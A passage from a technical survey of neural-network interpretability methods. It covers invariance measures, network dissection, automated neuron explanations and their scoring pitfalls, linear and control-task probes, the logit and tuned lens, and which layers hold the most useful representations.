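| Grating, turned stripes (orientation) | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, shifts | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video, 3-D rotation | 10.7 | 19.3 |

Pooling is designed to make a network tolerant of small shifts, so some of this improvement is unsurprising. The largest relative gain, about 80%, was for 3-D rotation, which the network was not designed to tolerate. But second-layer units also had larger receptive fields, 31 × 31 pixels compared with 11 × 11 in the first layer. A movement of a few pixels changes a smaller fraction of a larger field, which may account for part of the difference.

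### Choosing which units to average

Goodfellow and colleagues averaged only the top-scoring 20% of units when they compared depths. Suppose a network uses a fifth of its units for an object's orientation, another fifth for its position and the rest for its identity. The orientation units can represent orientation only if their responses change when the object turns. Averaging over all units would lower the network's score because of these changes, even though the network has separated the information well.

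Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, object that the 2009 paper gives no method for choosing this percentage and no justification for the 1% firing rate. Their own measure needs neither. They record a unit's activation for several images, each transformed in several ways, and compute

NV = (average variance across transformations of one image) / (average variance across images under one transformation).

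If one image gives activations of 1 and 3 at two angles, and another gives 7 and 9, the variance across angles is 2 and the variance across images is 18. NV is then 2/18, or about 0.11, so turning an image changes the activation much less than switching to the other image. An NV of 0 means complete invariance.

Quiroga and colleagues then trained small convolutional networks on images with increasingly varied rotations, rescalings and shifts, which should make the networks more invariant. NV changed as expected, mostly in the later, fully connected layers. The 2009 score did not, and in many cases was lower for networks trained on transformed images. This may be partly because Quiroga and colleagues changed the score. To save memory, they estimated each threshold by assuming that activations follow a bell curve. As they write the formula, the local rate also averages over a whole dataset,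 not just the inputs that activate the unit most.

A unit can be highly invariant without being useful. One that responds to an image's average brightness barely changes when the image turns, so it could score near 100 for rotation without distinguishing a cat from a car. A unit that is completely invariant to rotation can't distinguish a 6 from a 9. Goodfellow and colleagues also scored units by how much information their activations carried about the object categories in Caltech 101, a set of labelled photographs. None of their networks scored well, so the units had become more tolerant of movement without becoming selective for these objects.

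### Matching units to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, named units by comparing their activations with labelled images. They assembled a dataset, Broden, that covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept.

For each channel k, they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. They enlarged the channel's activation map to the size of the image and marked the pixels above the threshold, which gives a mask Mₖ. If L_c is the set of pixels labelled with concept c, the score is the intersection over union,

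IoU = Σ |Mₖ ∩ L_c| / Σ |Mₖ ∪ L_c|,

where the sums run over the images. Suppose that a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels in total, dogs cover 1,500, and 500 pixels are in both. The union has 1,000 + 1,500 − 500 = 2,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.25.

Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is so low that if the mask and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 80 is enough, even though 92% of the mask lies outside the concept. They report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The method is also biased against common concepts, because a mask covers only about 0.5% of the pixels. If a concept covers a fifth of all pixels, even a mask that lies entirely inside it has an IoU of only about 0.005/0.2 = 0.025.

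An extended version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, breaks down the units of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. People wrote descriptions of the units, and other people checked them. This table counts the units whose descriptions passed the check:

| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
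|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

The automatic labels showed the same shift from colours and textures to objects. For these interpretable units, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer, compared with 82% of the labels people wrote. In the fifth layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. Some of the gap comes from the fixed list of concepts. For one fourth-layer unit that a person described as "horizontal lines", the best match in Broden was "crosswalk". A unit that consistently detects something outside the list still gets a low score.

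### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues also asked whether single units match concepts better than arbitrary weighted sums of units do. They replaced the 256 channels of the fifth layer, f(x), with Qf(x), where Q is a random rotation, so each new unit was a weighted sum of all the old ones. For example, if the layer had only a dog unit d and a car unit c, a rotation by 45 degrees would produce (d + c)/√2 and (c − d)/√2. The first responds to both dogs and cars, so it is a poor match for either.

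After the rotation, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could undo it by multiplying by Qᵀ. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above a rotated representation, the network reached 51.7% accuracy on scenes, nearly the same as the 51.9% it reached when they retrained those layers without the rotation.

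Training had therefore aligned many concepts with single units, although the network's accuracy did not depend on this alignment. The BERT study described earlier seems to conflict with this, since its annotators found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons. However, the two studies used very different networks and very different tests. The annotators saw only the ten sentences with the highest activations, while IoU covers the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the top images for a rotated unit consistently showed heads, but its IoU showed a worse match across the dataset.

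The number of detectors is also a poor guide to accuracy. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, but accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. A version with three times as many channels in its fifth layer had many more detectors but about the same accuracy. Across different networks, those with more object detectors tended to do better on a new task, recognising people's actions. But the network that did best on it, a ResNet trained on ImageNet, had fewer object detectors than the same design trained on scenes.

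### Descriptions written by a language model

A language model can describe a unit without being limited to a fixed list of words. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons.

To score a description, a second model, the simulator, reads it and predicts the neuron's activation on every token of some test passages. If a is the true activation and â the prediction, the score is their correlation,

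r = Σ (a − mean a)(â − mean â) / √(Σ (a − mean a)² · Σ (â − mean â)²).

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations. Most scores were far lower. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the work, reports an average of 0.147 for one layer and a sharp drop in scores for neurons from larger models. A low score can result from a bad description, a weak simulator, or a neuron that no short description fits. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's.

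A high score can be misleading too. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a test has ten tokens, including one "stop" after "don't" and one in "bus stop". The description "the word stop" predicts activity on both, so its correlation with the feature's actual activity is 0.67. If the test has some other word in place of the second "stop", the same description scores a perfect 1.

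EleutherAI also tried two tasks that are easier than predicting every activation. In detection, a language model reads a description and decides which passages contain the feature. In fuzzing, the model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) includes an example for the description "tight end", a position in American football. One passage has those two words marked, and another wrongly has "about" and "men" marked. Neither task will reveal an overly broad description unless the wrong answers include near misses such as "bus stop", which are rare in randomly chosen passages.

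### Which scores can detect a bad description?

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 ways of scoring a description of a neuron. Its first example is a made-up neuron that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the description, and precision is the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron. "Animal" has a recall of 1, because all three pets are animals, but a precision of 0.5. "Dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 only for "pet", and is 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

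Two tests on units in vision and language models checked whether scores can detect a flawed description. The first randomly removed half of a correct concept's labels, as if the description were too narrow. The second added random labels until the concept was twice as common, as if the description were too broad. A good score should fall in both tests, but recall never fell when labels were added. This is a problem for the common practice of showing people a unit's top images and asking whether a description fits, which measures only recall.

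Many scores failed because most units are rarely active. One example is AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random activating input above a random non-activating one. If a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and a description fits those 10 and 10 others, the AUC is 0.9995, almost perfect, but the IoU is only 0.5.

Five scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve. Correlation passed only with randomly sampled inputs. Bills and colleagues had mixed random passages with passages that had very high activations. With that kind of sample, correlation fell for only 60% of units when labels were added. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident descriptions.

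Passing the two tests doesn't prove a score is reliable. Oikarinen and colleagues also used units whose meaning is known, such as a classifier's outputs, to measure how well each score separated correct descriptions from incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation, one of the scores, reached 0.88 with random sampling and 0.66 with the mixed sampling.

### Scores without learning, and without reading

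A high score for a feature's description may not be evidence that the network has learned much. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) scored descriptions of features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's representation as a sum of a few learned directions. In many settings, features from transformers with random weights scored about as well as features from trained ones. One plausible reason is that a random network still gives each word its own vector, so a feature can respond to a single word even if the network has learned nothing about language. Heap and colleagues recommend always reporting an untrained baseline and measuring how abstract the features are.

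*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in these scores to choices in the scoring pipeline. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives an extreme example from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features and stores fuzzing tests for those of GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia cuts most activating passages to 17 tokens centred on the strongest activation, so correct marks almost always include the middle token and incorrect marks almost never do.

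Chen tested a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the description. On 500 random features, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect examples) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from its code and infer which version it had used. But a rule that only counts the marks still reached 0.969, and it doesn't depend on the most uncertain part of the reconstruction.

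OpenAI's simulation data have a similar flaw. For each neuron, the five passages with the highest activations come first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 everywhere else gave an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it could not have used this shortcut. But a simulator can still get a respectable score by recognising active passages without knowing which tokens matter.

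For 49 features, one commercial model's scores on Neuronpedia's passages gave a similar ranking to its scores on passages cut at random places, with a rank correlation of 0.73, so Chen did not find that the shortcuts change which features look best. The descriptions also carry information about the features. On the randomly cut passages, where a token's position gives almost no clue, the same model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations. The correlation fell to 0.013 when Chen gave the model other features' descriptions.

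## How much information can be read out of each layer?

Scores for single units miss information that a layer represents across several units. Suppose two units' activations both vary for many reasons, and only the difference between them depends on whether a photograph contains a dog. Neither unit looks like a dog detector, but the layer has the information. Such combinations can be found with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a layer's whole representation.

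### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting a linear classifier at every layer of a network. One freezes the network's weights, runs labelled examples through it, and records each layer's representation hₖ. For each layer separately, one then looks for the weights W and biases b with which

softmax(Whₖ + b)

gives the correct labels the highest probability. (Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.) Finally, one tests the probes on new examples and plots their accuracy against depth. The probes send no gradient back into the network, so they don't change what they measure. Fitting them is also a convex problem, which means that the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

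In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, probes for the 1,000 object classes had an error of 99% on the input, 94% after the first of 16 blocks and 31% after the last. The error rose only once, from 76% to 77%. Alain and Bengio found this nearly steady decline surprising because training had not directly optimized the earlier blocks to make the classes linearly separable.

The comparison between layers isn't entirely fair. Each channel was reduced to a single number before the probes were fitted, so the probe after the first block had 256 inputs and the probe after the last had 2,048, and a probe with more inputs has an advantage. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all had 1,024 channels, so the number of inputs can't explain the whole trend.

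Probes can also reveal a fault that the test score doesn't show. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad network with 128 layers and added a connection that skipped the first half. The network could then learn to classify handwritten digits, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the skipped layers. Those layers' weights weren't zero, so a glance at them might not have revealed the fault.

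### Information that is present and information that is easy to read

It may seem odd that the classes become easier to predict with depth, since each layer has only the previous layer's output to work with. The XOR network from earlier shows how this can happen. A linear probe on its input would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a bias b that give a positive score to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a score of zero or less to (0, 0) and (1, 1):

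w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0,
b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No weights can satisfy both, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four inputs right. On the hidden layer, a linear probe can compute h₁ − 2h₂, which equals XOR.

The hidden layer makes XOR easy to read, yet it has less information than the input, since it can't distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1). If the four inputs are equally likely, it takes two bits to say which one occurred, but the hidden layer's three possible states, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, carry only 1.5 bits.

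The general rule is the data-processing inequality. If Y depends on X, and Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another. In other words, a layer can't recover information about an image that the layer before it has lost. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between information and ease of reading with a photograph of a lion and the same image file printed as a long list of codes. The codes lose nothing, but nobody could use them to spot the lion in time.

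The rule applies to a layer as a whole. In a language model, the vector for a single word can gain information with depth, because later layers mix in information from other words.

A probe's score depends on both the layer and the kind of probe. A powerful enough probe could read XOR directly from the pixels, and in a large network it could read almost anything the input contains. Some researchers prefer linear probes for this reason, while others use stronger ones because a layer may contain a property in a form that no linear probe can read.

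### When the probe learns the task itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check how much of the work a probe does by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in its sentence, and trained probes to predict the word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Dog" might be a verb every time it appears, and "run" an adjective. These tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe has to memorise them one word at a time. The selectivity of a probe is

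accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table gives results for ELMo's first layer above the word vectors. The nonlinear probe has one hidden layer, of 1,000 units unless stated.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The two larger probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the nonlinear one can also memorise nearly all the random tags. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags and made it much more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't reliably help.

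Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to read there. A probe can tag "the" correctly by recognising the word, without any representation of grammar.

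Two papers criticise the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control, so the two tasks differ in more than whether the tags are meaningful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. Its method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags, although other tests in the paper suggested that the method was the least able to learn a task by itself.

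The arithmetic in this second objection seems right to me, because a representation that makes word identity easy to read also makes the control task easy. Selectivity then depends on both the probe and the layer, so it is more useful for choosing between probes on one layer than for ranking layers.

### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to predict the labels, as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she must send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so better predictions mean fewer bits.

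In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block of t₁ labels costs log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it for the next block, and they repeat this until Bob has everything:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose 100 binary labels are sent in blocks of 10, 40 and 50. A probe on layer A gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 after seeing just 10 examples, so the total is 10 + 90 × 0.152, or about 24 bits. A probe on layer B is still at chance after 10 examples and reaches 0.9 only after 50, so the total is 10 + 40 + 50 × 0.152, or about 58 bits. The probes end up equally good, but the property is easier to learn from layer A.

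In a second version, the variational code, Alice sends a description of the probe's weights as well as the labels, so a more complicated probe makes the message longer.

On the part-of-speech tasks, the online code for ELMo's first layer took 96 kilobits for real tags and 515 for random ones. For the word vectors below that layer, the standard probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones, so the real tags were still much easier to learn. When Voita and Titov tried ten different probe designs on these word vectors, accuracy was higher on the random tags with eight of them, but the code was never shorter for the random tags.

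### Untrained networks

A probe's good score may owe little to training. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small, untrained convolutional network for handwritten digits. The error fell from 8% on the pixels to 2% in the later layers, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU. Random units can make a problem linearly separable by chance, and with enough of them a probe could read XOR from a random hidden layer. Probe scores should therefore be compared with those from an untrained network, as Saxe and colleagues recommended for classifiers.

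A random network is a strong baseline for language because it can pass on each word's identity and mix in information from neighbouring words. An untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors scored 96.3% for parts of speech with Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, close to the 96.6% of ELMo's second layer. Its selectivity was only 20.6, compared with 31.4 for the second layer. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) gave the probes less training data, and the untrained network's score then fell far below those of the trained networks.

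Code length shows the same difference without requiring us to choose a smaller dataset. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. For parts of speech, ELMo's first layer scored 97.8% and the random copy's scored 95.7%, but their online codes took 192 and 294 kilobits. Training didn't always shorten the code. In a test of whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for ELMo's second layer was slightly longer than the random copy's (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), although the online code was shorter.

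### Properties that come with other properties

A probe trained to detect one property may instead detect another that is correlated with it. If most photographs of cows show grass, a probe for cows can do well by detecting green. Comparing the result with a probe on an untrained network won't always reveal this, because the trained network may have learned to represent grass, which would improve the probe's accuracy even if the network doesn't represent cows.

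A control task can test whether a probe uses more than a suspected shortcut by keeping the shortcut and removing everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that only position can help predict them. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for another.

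*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between examples, which also preserves any effect of position. In a parity task, which extends XOR to longer inputs and depends on whether a count is odd or even, the control probes' accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well one can predict the property from simple inputs chosen in advance, and the ceiling is how well one can predict it from the full input. If R² is the share of a property's variance that a probe predicts, the normalised score is

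(R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, which requires estimating how much the studies truly differ. On familiar data, a probe for the studies' combined weight had an R² of 0.64, with a floor of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.82. On a new kind of data, the R² dropped to 0.40, but the floor rose to 0.09 and the ceiling fell to 0.47. The normalised score, which measures how far the R² lies between the floor and the ceiling, therefore went from 0.78 to 0.82. The R² dropped because the new data contained less of the information, not because the representation failed. The transformers' own predictions still had 12 to 15 times the error on the new data, so a stable normalised score does not guarantee accurate predictions.

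The ceiling is known exactly only in artificial tasks like this one. In other tasks researchers have to estimate it, and too low an estimate makes the probe look better than it is. The floor is easier to apply. Garg used the input text alone as a floor to test four well-known claims that language models represent geography, the board in the game Othello, truth, and their users' demographics. Some of the claims held up, but the input text largely explained the results behind others.

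### The logit lens and the tuned lens

For language models, there is a way to read intermediate layers without choosing a property or collecting labels. The model's last step multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies this last step early. If h is the residual stream after some layer, it computes

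LayerNorm(h) W_U,

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before W_U. The result is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing.

In GPT-2, these predictions move fairly steadily towards the final answer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the method is much less reliable for other models. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. In GPT-Neo, the lens consistently favoured some tokens over others. In most layers, its average predictions differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

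A two-token example shows how such a bias can arise. The example leaves out the rescaling and treats the two entries of the residual stream as the scores for "yes" and "no". After an early layer, the residual stream is (1, 3) for one input and (1, 6) for another. The later layers add (4, 0) to both, so the final scores are (5, 3), a "yes", and (5, 6), a "no". The logit lens predicts "no" for both inputs because it leaves out the constant that the later layers always add. Layers may also represent the same feature along different directions, which adding a constant cannot correct.

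The tuned lens deals with both problems by learning a matrix A and a constant b for each layer:

LayerNorm(Ah + b) W_U.

In the example, b = (4, 0) is enough. Belrose and colleagues fit A and b to reproduce the model's final probabilities rather than to predict the actual next token, so the fit doesn't improve if the lens learns facts that the model doesn't use. The lens's predictions were less biased and closer to the final ones throughout. A lens fitted to one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a small loss.

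The tuned lens is still a trained probe, so it may perform some of the computation that the later layers normally perform. An early prediction of "Paris" shows that a linear step can get from that layer to the model's answer, but not that the model has already computed that answer. Both lenses also describe a layer only in terms of the next token, although the layer may contain a lot of information that never affects which token is chosen.

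### What the output scores contain

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much of this extra information reaches the output. They showed images to three models that accept both pictures and text (Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B) and asked for a one-word answer to whether a certain object was present. Some images were computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and others were ordinary photographs. They then used linear probes to try to recover details of the image from the hidden states, from tuned-lens predictions and from the highest final logits.

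These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on the generated scenes. Colour and size are those of the object in the question, and the last column gives the average error in counting the other objects.

| Input to the probe | Colour | Size | Counting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Best hidden layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Tuned lens, two tokens at every layer | 62% | 81% | 1.13 |
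| Top two final logits | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Same number of final logits as tuned-lens values | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |

The top two logits, in practice those for "yes" and "no", contain little information about the object. Probes can recover its colour from a few dozen logits as accurately as from the best hidden layer. This matters for privacy because many companies let users see the top 20 logits, and probes recovered many details from those alone at better than chance.

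Some of the scores need a baseline like the one Garg proposes. The question always named the object's shape and often its colour, as in "yellow sphere", so a probe could predict these from the text alone. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated the attributes that the question mentioned from those it didn't. Probes did better on the mentioned attributes, but they could also predict the unmentioned ones from the final logits, and that information must have come from the image.

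Probes on hidden states always did best at an intermediate layer, though the last layer was usually about as good. For logits, the last layer was best, and the logits that the tuned lens produced from earlier layers were almost always much worse. The paper doesn't test why, but a possible explanation is that a probe on a hidden state can use any direction in it, and image details may be easiest to read before the model concentrates on its one-word answer. The tuned lens only approximates the final logits, so it can easily lose faint traces of colour in the scores of unlikely words, especially as the researchers had fitted their lenses to text without images.

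### Do the results hold on new data?

How probe performance changes from the first layer to the last also depends on the dataset. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) used 11 other image datasets to fit linear probes throughout a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The less a dataset resembled the original training images, the worse the last layers did compared with the middle ones. After the network was trained further on the dataset being probed, the last layers were best again. The steady improvement that Alain and Bengio saw may therefore be typical only of data similar to the network's training data.

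A probe's accuracy also depends on where in the layer it is placed. Each transformer layer contains a small two-step network that expands the representation to four times its width, applies a nonlinearity and shrinks it again. On images with speckle noise, the best probe just after the nonlinearity scored 63.4%, compared with 59.8% at the layer's output, where researchers usually put probes. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the output was better, at 92.1% compared with 85.3% just after the nonlinearity. Extra width alone doesn't explain the gain on noisy images, because probes just before the nonlinearity had the same number of inputs as those just after it and scored only 59.9%.

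Odonnat and colleagues fitted a new probe for each dataset. A harder test is to fit a probe on some datasets and apply it unchanged to another. *Latent Undertow* (2026) did this with probes for the intent behind a prompt, leaving out each of 29 datasets in turn. The AUC was 0.998 on new examples from the training datasets, but the best type of probe averaged 0.918 on the datasets left out. The paper concludes that the probes had learned a mixture of intent and surface features of the training datasets. A random split of the examples can't reveal this, because the same surface features appear in both the training and test examples.

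When a probe fails on new data, the layer may still contain the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Probes fitted to one kind of task did badly on another, but new linear probes fitted to the second task worked well, so correctness was readable in both cases, along different directions. This is a problem for using probes as monitors, since there may be no labels for refitting them to the next kind of input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which tests probes for detecting attempts at cyber-misuse, still lists changes in the data as a difficult problem, both for probes and for language models used as classifiers.

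## Which layer holds the most useful representation?

A probe tests a layer by fitting a small classifier to it. A more demanding test is to train a new network on top of the layer for a different task. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski and colleagues did this for every layer of a network much like AlexNet.

### Copying layers into a new network

Yosinski et al. (2014) randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two sets of 500, A and B, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each. They then copied the first n layers of network A into a new network, froze them, gave the remaining layers random weights and trained those on B. If the new network does as well as network B, the copied layers are general enough for both tasks. If it does worse, the copied layers may be specific to A.

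But freezing layers can do damage by itself. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues also copied the first n layers of network B, froze them and retrained the rest on B. The copied features suit the task perfectly here, so any loss must have another cause. The total loss from transfer can then be split in two:

acc(B) − acc(A→B) = [acc(B) − acc(B→B)] + [acc(B→B) − acc(A→B)],

where A→B is the network with layers copied from A, and B→B is the control. The first bracket is the cost of separating layers that had learned to work together, which the paper calls co-adaptation. The second is the cost of features that are specific to A.

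Network B classified 62.5% of its images correctly. Copying one or two layers barely reduced accuracy, whichever network they came from. When the copy stopped at layer 4 or 5, even the control was clearly worse than network B. Training all the layers together had produced a good solution that retraining only the upper layers did not recover. When the copy stopped at layer 6 or 7, the control was almost as accurate as network B. Broken co-adaptation therefore caused most of the transfer loss at layers 3 to 5, and specific features caused most of it at layers 6 and 7. Without the control, the loss at the middle layers could easily have been mistaken for evidence that they were already specialised.

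A random split makes the two tasks similar, since each set gets about half of ImageNet's 13 kinds of cat. Yosinski and colleagues therefore tried a second split, which separated 551 classes of man-made things from 449 classes of natural ones. With all seven layers copied, accuracy fell by 25%, compared with 8% for the random split.

Features from a distant task were still much better than random ones. Accuracy dropped quickly when the first one or two layers had random weights, and was close to chance with three or more. Training failed to converge with three random layers, so other settings might have worked better, but the result supports the earlier doubt about extending Saxe and colleagues' findings to deep networks.

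The losses disappeared when the copied layers could keep training on B. Networks that started with A's layers were 1.6% more accurate, on average, than networks trained only on B. They had trained for longer, but they were also 1.4% more accurate than a control that had trained for just as long.

A transfer test and a probe can rank layers very differently. Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly because six or seven trainable layers remained above them. Alain and Bengio's linear probe, with no layers above it, had an error of 94% after the first block of ResNet-50. So which layer is most useful depends on what will be built on top of it.

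### When a middle layer beats the last

Most recent work either passes a frozen layer's representation to a small classifier or just measures the distances between representations. It usually takes these representations from the last layer.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared layers on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Their models included Pythia and Llama 3, transformers that predict the next token; BERT, which fills in hidden words; and Mamba, which carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer, often near the middle of the network, beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had already reported gains of at least 2% on the same benchmark for three architectures.

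Newer models show a smaller gap. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, using 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. Moving the probe from the end of the last layer to the end of the layer at 60% depth changed average accuracy by −1.1 to +1.3 points, with a mean of about +0.5.

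The kind of task may explain part of the difference. Of Skean and colleagues' 32 tasks, 22 involved clustering, reranking or comparing pairs of texts rather than ordinary classification. These tasks generally depend on distances between representations. A trained classifier can give a useless direction a weight of zero, but a distance includes every direction, so the last layer's shortcomings may matter more in these tasks.

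Position within a layer mattered more to Odonnat and colleagues' probes than depth alone. Halfway through each transformer layer, a normalisation step rescales the residual stream. Probing just after this step, again at 60% depth, raised average accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points in all nine models. Rescaling can't add information, so it probably makes the information easier for a classifier to use.

For images, the same study covered 15 models and 18 datasets, and probing at the best place scored up to 10 points higher than probing at the end of the last layer. Odonnat and colleagues also cite Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025), which found the best representations in the intermediate layers of models trained by contrasting matched and unmatched examples.

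*Unlocking Chemical Insights* (Pinto, 2025) compared the layers of five molecular encoders, which turn a chemical structure into a list of numbers. It tested them on 22 tasks that involved predicting properties that matter for drugs, such as absorption and toxicity. An intermediate layer beat the last one in 81% of the combinations of encoder and task, though no single depth was best in all of them. Using the best intermediate layer instead of the last one raised scores by 5.4% on average and by up to 28.6%.

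The results for video are more mixed. *LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studied seven models that process video, most of them together with text. In six of them, an intermediate layer beat the last layer on at least one clip classification or clustering task. The largest gap was in Gemma 4, where layer 13 beat the last layer by 0.168 on clustering (on a scale from 0 to 1) and by 8.2 points on one classification task. Across 21 comparisons, the best layer was about 2.5 points better than the last.

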